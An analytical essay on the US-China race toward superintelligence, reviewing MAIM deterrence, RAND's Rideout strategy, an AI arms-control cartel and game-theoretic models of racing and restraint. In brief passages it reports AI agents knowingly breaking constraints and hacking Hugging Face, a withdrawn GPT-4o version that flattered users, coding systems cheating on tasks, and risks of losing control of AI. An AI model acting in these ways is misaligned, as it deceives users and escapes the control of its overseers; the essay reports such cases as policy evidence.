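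They also argue that MAIM is worth having even if it stops nobody. It could steer developers away from the riskiest methods, make a leader spend money on protection instead of research, and show who refuses to negotiate. This claim is much more modest, and more believable, than the claim that no power would dare to seek a monopoly.

Delaney has estimated how likely MAIM is to work as a whole if China wants to stop the United States. The estimate combines three guesses: about a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence, a 60% chance that China, if it expects this, delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works. Raising each guess by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

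Delaney does not calculate the chance that China attacks American AI and the United States does not back down, but the same figures put it at 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. Refusing to back down would not necessarily lead to war. Still, if these guesses are roughly right, MAIM produces two open confrontations between nuclear powers for every three cases in which it works.

### Protect, threaten or reassure

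In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller gives three ways a state could deter attacks on its own AI. The state can make an attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish the attacker, or make peace more attractive.

The first, "protect and preempt", includes hiding facilities, shooting down missiles, and keeping spare capacity at home or with allies. These measures don't depend on anybody believing a promise, but the state has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever the state left unprotected. Protection also does little to deter an attack that costs almost nothing. If a cyberattack costs 1 and has a 2% chance of gaining the attacker 100, it is worth trying, even though it will nearly always fail. "Preempt" means attacking the other side's weapons before it can use them. In a contest between the United States and China, that could start the war the strategy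 was supposed to prevent.

"Threaten and respond" is cheaper, because both countries already have powerful armed forces. Their nuclear weapons probably deter large attacks on either side's AI industry. Small or secret attacks are harder to deter, because nobody would start a nuclear war over a damaged transformer. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not be enough either, because a state that is losing the race might be willing to lose its own data centres to destroy the leader's better ones. A government could make its threats more believable by putting data centres near towns, where an attack would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres in remote places to make escalation less likely.

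"Reassure and reward" could include technology exchange between American and Chinese companies, more openness about AI projects, or a multinational project in which American allies restrain Washington. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals will believe actions over words. Rewards work best if they continue as long as the other side behaves well. Rewards that share the benefits of AI could also reduce the incentive to race. But the leader may stop needing the arrangement, and the rewards would then end when the laggard is weakest.

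States would probably combine the three approaches, but some measures undermine others. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also make it better at attacking, and a government cannot both fully protect its data centres and leave them exposed as a gesture of goodwill. Mueller therefore favours measures that help with one approach without harming the others. The clearest example is the ability to trace secret attacks to whoever carried them out, which makes the threat of retaliation more believable and reduces the risk that a victim will blame an innocent country.

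### Riding out the transition

RAND's main alternative to MAIM resembles Mueller's first approach but omits preemption. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to survive the arrival of AGI instead of staking its security on getting there first. They do not propose slowing the race either. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, so that a rival would gain little from attacking and could not turn a sudden advance into a victory. The idea comes from the Cold War, when second-strike forces made the superpowers' rivalry more stable.

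A government that trusts that it can ride out a surprise can wait for better information. Under MAIM, it has to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence and act before it is too late, while under Rideout it mainly has to notice new weapons early enough to counter them. Rideout also involves fewer threats, and most of what a government builds for it, such as spare power lines and backup data centres, can't hurt anyone.

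In the earlier formula for a leader's window of advantage, W = D + R − B, Rideout aims to shorten D (the time before a rival notices a new weapon) and R (the time the rival then needs to field a countermeasure). Suppose the weapon takes four years to build, and the rival needs two years to notice it and three to respond, so the leader has an advantage for one year. If the rival cuts each delay by a year, its countermeasure is ready a year before the weapon. But if the weapon is software that takes three months to produce, the same cuts still leave the leader with an advantage for two years and nine months.

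The greatest danger for Rideout is therefore a fast intelligence explosion, in which new weapons arrive faster than anyone can counter them. *Analytical Evaluation Report (2026)*, an unsigned blog review, argues that in this case riding out the transition might only postpone defeat. The reviewer also sees a contradiction in Frelinger and Mueller's proposal to create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The reviewer doubts that an intelligence centre could warn of the dangerous weapons AGI makes possible if nobody can reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI.

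The contradiction is only partial. An intelligence service could miss a better algorithm and still spot orbital missile interceptors years before they were ready. But it would be less likely to detect a cyberweapon, or a discovery like the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026. Rideout looks strongest against the slow, expensive parts of a disarming strike and weakest against software attacks.

The reviewer is also right to question the claim that Rideout would be relatively cheap. Backup data centres and stronger security cost money, and they may slow down the companies that have to pay for them. Private companies own most American AI, and Mueller concedes that they may resist such measures unless they see the need. Another RAND paper offers them a selfish reason to cooperate, which is that if damaging AI incidents become common, the companies and countries that manage them best may gain an advantage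 over the rest.

Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" proposes a similar programme of resilience and adds a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely and keep its own from falling far behind. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between the two countries. The plan depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that there is no single moment when one side could gain total dominance. The danger that MAIM addresses is unlikely to arise if this forecast is right. If it is wrong, a pledge not to attack helps the leader most.

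### Why not ordinary arms control?

States could also try to agree on limits. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, think that a conventional treaty on AI would fail because AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine the software closely to tell them apart. But AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close examination would expose secrets unrelated to the treaty.

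Nuclear energy differs in both respects. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit a power station without learning much about the host country's tanks or aircraft, so Vaynman and Volpe reject the popular idea of a similar agency for AI. An inspector who saw enough of a frontier model to be sure it had no military use might also see enough to copy it or find its weaknesses.

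One proposal is for states to try to make military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. Rocketry provides a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put their missiles in hardened underground silos and left their space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Governments built the silos to protect the missiles, but a side effect was that the missiles became easier to count.

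Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an AI "cartel" to set common rules for weapons. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or separate networks, and produce explanations of their decisions that an auditor could check. Members would share advanced technology only with countries that followed the rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports, works in a similar way and kept India from buying sensitive technology until 2008.

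A cartel would need AI companies to take part, and Vaynman and Volpe think self-interest could persuade them. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. AI companies that want military contracts would face a similar choice. Governments might also have a shared interest. Root (2026) models the race as a series of games in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that growing risks from misuse, misaligned AI or proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

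The plan's weakness is its assumptions, which Vaynman and Volpe state in a footnote. A cartel is possible only if a member who cheats gains a small advantage that it cannot keep secret for long, and if the first state to reach AGI does not gain an overwhelming ability to eliminate its opponents. So the cartel could help manage an arms race among near-equals, but it would not work in the one case that could produce a singleton. A watermark also identifies only the weapons that a state declares. An intelligence explosion in a civilian laboratory might break none of the rules until someone used the results to build a weapon.

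A limit on chips might avoid part of the dead zone, because inspectors can count chips, confirm where they are and perhaps measure how much power they use without reading the software that runs on them. This would expose fewer secrets than inspecting a model, though inspectors would also learn much less. The agreement could limit how fast a project grows, but inspectors could not tell from the chips what the project was for, and better algorithms would gradually let it do more with the same number of chips.

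### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | What states must observe | What it threatens or offers | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | How close a rival's AI is to doing research without people | Sabotage, rising to strikes on data centres | A false alarm starts a war, or sabotage only delays the leader |
| Mueller: protect | Weak points in their own AI industry | An attack that achieves little | The attacker finds what nobody protected |
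| Mueller: threaten | Who carried out an attack | Punishment that outweighs the gain | Attacks are too small or too secret to punish |
| Mueller: reassure | Whether the other side keeps its promises | Openness, trade and shared technology | The leader no longer needs to keep them |
| AGI Rideout | New AI-enabled weapons | Resilience and quick countermeasures | New weapons arrive faster than anyone can counter them |
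| AI cartel | Markings on military AI | Markets and technology for members | Secret cheating brings a large advantage |

MAIM's requirement in the second column is the hardest to meet, because the watching state has to judge an opponent's research while it is still going on. The requirements for Rideout and the cartel are easier, but both strategies assume that a lead will not grow too quickly. If AI progress is gradual, Rideout seems safer, since it needs no agreement with China and mistakes in it do not lead directly to an attack. If progress is very fast, nothing in the table works well. MAIM is at least meant to stop the leader in time, but the watching state would have only a few months to act and would depend on intelligence that might well be wrong.

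A government would also find it hard to start with one strategy and switch to the other. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection of data centres as a sign that a state means to break out, especially if it also refused inspections, whereas Frelinger and Mueller think resilience helps to keep the peace. China could not tell from the construction alone which strategy an American government was following. The protection would also take years to build, and a rival that feared its completion would have a reason to act first. An American government that chose Rideout would therefore do well to begin early, while neither side thinks the other is close to a decisive lead, and to invite Chinese inspectors to see at least part of the construction.

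## Does a winner-take-all prize make racing rational?

Defenders of MAIM and of Rideout both expect states to race. The usual explanation is that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, so no state can risk coming second. This winner-take-all prize may not exist, because a nuclear-armed rival is hard to disarm. Even if it does, racing could be a mistake, because a superintelligence built in a hurry might escape control and ruin the winner along with everyone else.

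### A race between two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If a state wins the race, it gains 100 and its rival loses 100. If there is a disaster, neither wins and each loses 900. A state that races alone wins unless there is a disaster, and if both race, they are equally likely to win. The risk of disaster is 15% if one state races and 20% if both do, because competition leaves less time for safety.

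A state that races alone can expect

(0.85 × 100) − (0.15 × 900) = −50

while the rival that held back can expect

(0.85 × −100) − (0.15 × 900) = −220

If both race, each is as likely to gain 100 as to lose 100, so only the disaster counts, and each can expect 0.2 × −900, or −180. The table gives the payoff to the state that is choosing:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −220 |
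| Race | −50 | −180 |

A state does best to match its rival, holding back if the rival holds back and racing if it races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state can gain by changing course alone. Both states would much prefer mutual restraint, but each needs some confidence that the other will hold back. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 44% chance that its rival will.

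A winner-take-all race is a different game from the prisoner's dilemma, which people often use to describe the AI race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, gives the example of a nuclear arms race in which building weapons costs 1 and a state that builds them alone takes 2 from its rival. A state that builds gains 1 instead of 0 if its rival doesn't build, and loses 1 instead of 2 if its rival does. Both states therefore build and lose 1 each, although they would have lost nothing if neither had built.

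The AI race in the table would also be a prisoner's dilemma if the disaster were milder. Racing alone brings an expected gain of 85 from the prize, so it is worthwhile as long as the loss from a disaster is below about 567 (85 ÷ 0.15). If the loss is above 1,700, a state should hold back even when its rival races, because joining the race adds five percentage points of risk, and 5% of 1,700 is 85. Depending on the size of the loss, racing for the same prize can be rational always, never, or only for a state that expects its rival to race.

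### Before the race starts

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, studied the lower of these two limits, where restraint first becomes stable. In their model, two countries choose between careful development and an accelerated programme that neglects safety. Exactly one of them gets AGI. Coming first is worth A, coming second is worth B, and if either country accelerates, both bear an expected cost c. A careful country has a chance x of beating an accelerating one, where x is less than 0.5. Mutual restraint is stable if

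c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

The right-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, and it can be much smaller than the advantage of coming first. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and a careful country still wins 30% of the time against one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. A 2% risk of losing 900 in a disaster is an expected loss of 18, which is more than 16, so even this small risk would make restraint stable.

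The result is encouraging mainly because, in this model, careful countries still get AGI at no shared cost and second place is worth something. If second place meant subjugation, B would be far below zero and the cost needed for restraint would be much higher. The two countries also have to agree about the risk. Abraham and colleagues add that each must be able to verify what the other is doing, since a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

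In the model, the countries also choose again in every round until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose that accelerating alone would bring a net gain of 10 if AGI arrived in the current round. If there is a 5% chance that it will, careful development has to earn only about 0.5 more per round than acceleration to keep restraint stable. If the chance is 50%, careful development has to earn 10 more. The threat of permanent acceleration in later rounds can also discourage cheating, but it weakens as later rounds become less likely. States can therefore agree on restraint more easily while AGI still seems far away.

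Root's games for RAND give less reason to expect cooperation. When the United States and China play only once, each does best by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. This result requires that each state value weakening its rival more than the growth it gives up. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. Repeated play can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model, but Root's result shows that it does not reliably produce cooperation. In Root's games, the two countries cooperate only when the dangers to both grow.

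### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

The upper limit in the worked game, above which a state should hold back even against a racing rival, exists only because a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose instead that the risk is 15% whether one state races or both do, and let D be the cost of a disaster. Against a racing rival, a state can expect

Race: −0.15D

Hold back: −85 − 0.15D

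The disaster term D appears in both lines, so racing is better by 85 whether D is 900 or 9 million. Even the prospect of extinction gives a state no reason to hold back if it is sure that its rival will race. Abraham and colleagues' shared cost works the same way, since it does not depend on how many countries accelerate. They acknowledge that their results could change if two racers caused more danger than one.

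Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect" and applies it to a race already under way. Either state can deploy AGI at any time, at a cost of I. With probability π the AI is safe and the first state to deploy gets a prize worth V. Otherwise both states lose D. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is better than coming second when

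πV > I

but it is better than having no AGI at all only when

πV > I + (1 − π)D

Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region". A state there deploys its AI even though it expects a loss, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. If the AI is 80% likely to be safe, deployment costs 10 and a disaster costs 900, the region covers every prize worth between 12.5 and 237.5. With a prize of 100, for example, a state can expect −110 if it deploys first and −180 if its rival does. Doubling the cost of a disaster would raise the top of the region to 462.5 but leave the bottom at 12.5. A worse disaster would therefore not deter either state from racing, but it would widen the range of prizes for which both expect to lose.

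Under nuclear deterrence, a state can avoid war by not launching a first strike, but holding back in Tan's race does not avoid the disaster.

The risk of disaster gives a state a reason to hurry if it believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a government thinks its AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. Deploying first then reduces the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth 90 if a disaster means a loss of 900. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Both sides can believe at once that their own AI is safer. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightened everyone, would slow the race by itself, and it might even speed the race up.

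These results depend on the assumption that if one state waits, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous AI. But in Tan's model, AI becomes safer as researchers spend more time on it, and a rival under less pressure might give them that time. If a state that waited raised its rival's chance of deploying a safe AI from 80% to 85%, waiting would be better whenever the loss from a disaster exceeded 1,400 (again with a prize of 100).

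The cancellation also requires certainty that the rival will race. In the worked game with equal risks, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 63% chance that its rival will do the same. If the loss from disaster is 9,000 instead of 900, a 6% chance is enough. Governments are seldom certain what a rival will do, so fear of disaster can still restrain them unless they become sure that the rival will race.

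### Can one state reduce the danger by pausing?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In their model, a racing state accepts a 15% risk of disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses develops its AI more slowly but with no risk. The risk of disaster therefore depends on which state wins, so it no longer cancels out when a state compares racing with pausing.

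The formulas in the paper's appendix imply that a mutual pause between two evenly matched states becomes stable when a disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. This assumes that the winner gets everything and that there is fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to build a superintelligence. When a disaster is more than 8.9 times as bad as winning is good, a state should pause even if its rival races. Between these limits, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in the worked game, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other.

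Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then adds less to the chance of winning. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers them.

If one state is well ahead, the leader may want to pause while the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused, and a disaster is 2.5 times as bad as winning is good. The leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, and at this level of danger it considers the risk worth taking. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". A moratorium would have to give the laggard some other reason to join, such as a share of the benefits.

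The model's weakness is its definition of a pause. Against a racing rival, an evenly matched state that pauses still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, and would build it safely, so its restraint cuts the overall risk from 15% to about 12%. But a state that really stopped work would have no chance of winning, so its restraint would not make anyone safer. The disaster would again cancel out of the choice between racing and pausing, as it does in Tan's model. The paper therefore makes a better case for slow, careful development than for a one-sided moratorium. The argument for a mutual pause is less vulnerable to this objection, because if both states really stop, neither will build a superintelligence that could cause a disaster.

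### Would a bigger lead be safer?

States and companies also choose how carefully to race. In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that differ in skill and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The fastest team builds the first powerful AI, and its precautions determine the risk of disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

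If two teams know each other's skill, the leader can stay ahead with precautions equal to its lead divided by enmity. Suppose full precautions score 1, the lead is 0.2 on the same scale, and enmity is 1. If the leader takes precautions of 0.5, the laggard can overtake it by cutting its own to just below 0.3. To prevent this, the leader must cut its precautions to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, the chance falls to 60%. If the teams are equally skilled, neither takes any precautions.

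More teams make the race more dangerous. Better information about rivals does too, because a team that knows exactly how far ahead it is also knows how much safety it must give up to stay there. The high risks follow from two assumptions, that every precaution slows a team down and that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel and colleagues dropped the second assumption, which is one reason restraint does better in their model.

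A larger lead should then be safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this part of his case for winning in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He expected superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage and feared that a dictatorship could use it to rule permanently. If the United States had a healthy lead, he argued, it could "cash in" part of it by spending extra time on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 would cut the risk of disaster from 80% to 40% when enmity is 1.

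But racing may not produce a lead. If China responds by racing too, the gap may stay the same while both sides take fewer precautions. American companies also compete with one another. A company that is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals and three weeks ahead of an American one can spend only three weeks on extra safety work, unless the government makes both slow down together.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on several other conditions. China must not start a preventive war while the United States builds its lead. China must then give in to American pressure, or the United States must be able to disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. American leaders must also want to use their lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in an administration that has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance".

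They see three dangers in a race. The United States could lose, the race could cause a war, and both sides could lose control of the AI. As evidence of the third danger, they cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more. They also point to AI systems that knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them, as when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026.

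Having more developers increases this danger, because the least cautious one may decide what happens to everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, including several whose leaders dismissed safety concerns. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will do so. Few of those 72 programmes could afford to build a frontier model today, but a handful of serious competitors would be enough to create the problem.

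Rendall and colleagues hope that countries could work together on safety research even if they agreed on nothing else. In the worked game, this research would help two states that were already racing. If it cut their risk from 20% to 10%, each side's expected loss would fall from 180 to 90. But it would also make racing more tempting. If the risk from a lone racer fell from 15% to 7.5%, the racer's payoff would rise from −50 to +25, and mutual restraint would no longer be stable. Safety research and an agreement to hold back therefore work best together.

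### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) accepts the premises of people like Aschenbrenner, who think the United States must race, but argues that they are reasons not to race. Those premises are that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their survival. But then China must understand it too, so it would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished.

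According to Katzke and Futerman, a state could avoid this danger in three ways. Its rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but that contradicts the premise that governments are well informed. The state might keep its project secret, but a project this large would be very hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win the race, but then the race is close and the United States may lose it.

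The same premises make losing control more dangerous. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat those of the country that built it. A decisive advantage requires very fast improvement, and developers would find it hardest to keep control while the AI was improving that fast. Katzke and Futerman add that even an AI under control would give whoever commanded it enormous power at home.

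They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. The worked game shows how the risk of war could create this dilemma. If a disaster lowered payoffs by only 300, racing alone would be worth 40, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. But the rival might respond to a lone racer by starting a war that lowers the racer's payoff by 900. If the chance of this is more than about 4%, racing alone is no longer worthwhile and mutual restraint is stable again.

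The argument leaves out a fourth way an attack could be avoided, in which the rival understands the threat but is too afraid of nuclear retaliation to act. Katzke and Futerman reply that the rival might gamble on a limited attack, using malware or conventional weapons, and hope the war stayed small. That is possible, but the premises then imply only a risk of war. Burdette and Demelash thought that risk was low. A government that put it at 1% could still decide to race without contradicting itself.

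Katzke and Futerman are also more hopeful about inspections than Vaynman and Volpe, who placed AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and to play no part in the ordinary economy. This would be true of a secret government laboratory, but it is much less true when private companies lead the field and use the same data centres to serve customers and train their next models.

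### Is a short race safer than a long one?

In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps compares the period before AGI with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She hopes a faster race would shorten the period before AGI. Once AGI existed, it could help governments avoid misunderstandings, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions. Rivals could build their own simulators and agree on common formats and tests, without having to share one system.

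Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners. He notes that AI companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Better testing methods could explain part of the change, but they should also have reduced the number of known faults that reached the public. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding systems sometimes cheated on their tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

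Their disagreement is partly about dates. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Suppose that uncertainty causes a 1% risk of war each year. The total risk is about 18% over 20 years but only about 5% over five, so a faster race could prevent a lot of danger. But if AGI is only three years away, reaching it two years sooner reduces the risk from 3% to 1%, so racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than two percentage points to the risk of an accident. At the end of 2026, Kreps's estimate of 15 to 30 years looks much too long, which weakens his argument considerably.

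She also assumes that governments can see one another's test results, training run sizes and other signs of progress, but admits that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that does not. Openness may also fail to calm a close race. Tan expects reliable monitoring to reassure states while their rivals are clearly years from AGI, but to cause a final sprint when a laggard sees that the leader is about to finish. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. It would therefore be best to set up monitoring early and agree beforehand on what happens when a state gets close to AGI.

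### Changing the payoffs

If the payoffs make states race, appeals for caution will probably not stop them. Tan proposes changing the payoffs by making unsafe deployment more expensive and second place more attractive.

The first is liability, which would require a developer to put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deploying AGI and to forfeit it if the AI proved unsafe. Only the first to deploy risks this money, so it does not cancel out as the shared disaster does. To make a developer as careful as someone who counted both sides' losses, the deposit would have to be twice each side's loss from the disaster, or 1,800 in the earlier example. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the loss from global ruin, but even a much smaller deposit would help. A deposit of 450 would raise the bottom of the suicide region from 12.5 to 125, so a prize of 100 would no longer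 be worth rushing for.

Tan also describes a stricter rule, under which a developer forfeits the deposit if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The formula does not include this rule, but it would allow the liability to be much smaller. The developer in the example has only a 20% chance of losing the 450, so a certain loss of 90 would deter it just as much. The payment would also be due before a disaster, while people were still alive to collect it.

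A government could impose such a rule on companies in its own country, though it might exempt them if it feared losing the race. No court could impose the rule on the United States or China. Tan accepts that a leader might give up even a large deposit for total dominance.

Prize-sharing addresses that temptation directly. The winner would promise part of its gains to the loser, perhaps through a treaty based on the "windfall clause", an existing proposal for redistributing extraordinary profits from AI. But in Tan's model, a modest share has little effect. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize raises the bottom of the suicide region only from 12.5 to 25. The loser must receive about 49% before the states are as cautious as they should be, and winning is then worth barely more than losing.

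Sharing the prize does more to encourage restraint if a second racer adds to the danger. In the first version of the worked game, if an agreement cut both the winner's gain and the loser's loss from 100 to 50, holding back against a racing rival would be worth −177.5, while racing would still be worth −180. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, though only narrowly.

However, a state that won decisively could break its promise to share and keep everything, and its rival knows this. The promise would be more believable if the rival received its share early, for example as its own copies of the leader's models or part-ownership of data centres in neutral countries. Even then, money and medicines would not compensate a government that expected to lose its independence.

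Nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike can lower the stakes of a race even if the winner promises nothing. If the laggard keeps them, the leader gains less by winning and the laggard loses less by coming second, much as they would under an agreement to share the prize. A leader that wanted its rival to slow down would have a reason to leave the rival's nuclear-armed submarines alone, and to say so before the race became close.

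## Do governments expect a single winner?

Leaders often say that AI will have a winner, but they can say this without giving anything up. A government that really expected the first state with superintelligence to dominate all the others would probably make sacrifices to be first. It might take over its leading AI companies, refuse to sell its rival any useful chips, or move money out of other weapons. American policy only partly fits this expectation. Chinese policy shows little public sign of it, though at least two senior Chinese military scholars have taken the idea seriously.

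### American words and American money

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). It also recommended long-term government contracts for AI and cloud companies, and priority for them in defence supplies. No other official American body had called for a race so plainly. But the commission cannot spend money or pass laws, and two years later private companies were still building the leading American models.

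President Trump often talks about winning. In a television interview in July 2026 he said that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). The remark does not make clear what winning would mean beyond coming first. He compared AI with the internet, which made American companies very rich but did not let the United States disarm anyone. He also spent much of the interview on electricity for data centres. This suggests that he was thinking at least partly of an economic prize.

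Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins came in September, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He was using the importance of winning as a reason not to regulate, which a president might do whether or not he expected the winner to dominate the world.

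The administration's vocabulary can also mislead. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. In September the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which the Chinese government's statement called the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). An American official who talks about the risks of SI may therefore mean ordinary chatbots, and the name of the dialogue is not evidence that either government expects superintelligence soon.

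The Pentagon also describes military AI as a race, but mainly a race to adopt it. In January 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he judged that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. A plan like this can give an army an advantage over one that adopts AI more slowly. It does not depend on one country having a model that nobody else has, since other countries can also study or buy a publicly released model. It does depend on companies cooperating, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has shown that they may not.

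Most AI funding comes from outside government. Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, put private American investment in AI at more than $100 billion in 2024, and said that the largest cloud companies were spending several times as much on AI infrastructure in 2025. The Defense Department's whole budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion. Investors can earn a return by selling software to businesses in a world with several AI powers. Their spending may produce the technology that would make a singleton possible, but it is not evidence that anyone in government expects one.

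### What chip controls reveal

Chip controls are better evidence, because the United States loses sales by imposing them. The US government has both loosened and tightened them. It allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this and earlier loosening as signs that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

Chinese companies had also been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which let them use Nvidia chips without importing any. The United States partly closed this route in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it has since 19 November required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases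 to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

A delay of that size could matter a lot if AI research is speeding up. But a government that thought a lead of a few months would decide the future of the world probably would not have allowed the sale of H200s to its main rival. The United States may have believed that sales would help it in the long run by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. That strategy is reasonable in a long commercial contest, but much harder to defend if the contest will soon be permanently decided.

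### How a Chinese general wrote about AGI

In January 2025 PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, published a full-page article titled *AGI带来的战争思考* ("Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI"). Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote it, worked at the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu had been a major general and had led the design of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

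Rong and Hu argue that existing AI mostly improves weapons that armies already have. They expect AGI to be different, above all because it would speed up science and technology. If two sides had very unequal AGI, the weaker might have no chance to act, and a war might be decided in simulation before it began. They warn that an advantage for the attacker could make striking first the best defence, which is the fear behind preventive war. They urge readers to learn to work with AGI and to guard against a surprise attack by an opponent that has it.

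This comes close to the idea of a decisive advantage. But Rong and Hu also think AGI will spread easily, because it is cheaper to acquire than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and fits into many kinds of equipment. They worry that countries will rush immature AGI weapons into battle and that small states will join a new arms race. If AGI does spread, no state will have it to itself for long. They also say armies with little experience of AGI will tend to overestimate what an enemy's AGI can do, and they doubt it would deter anyone unless people let it fire weapons on its own. They never say that China should try to get AGI first.

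The article shows that the PLA's own press had treated AGI as something quite unlike ordinary software, so it would be wrong to assume that Chinese officers have never thought about it. But it was a single article in a discussion section, which is not policy even in an official newspaper. It does not seem to have started a debate, and Chinese military writing over the next year dealt mostly with practical matters, such as buying AI systems and connecting them to command networks.

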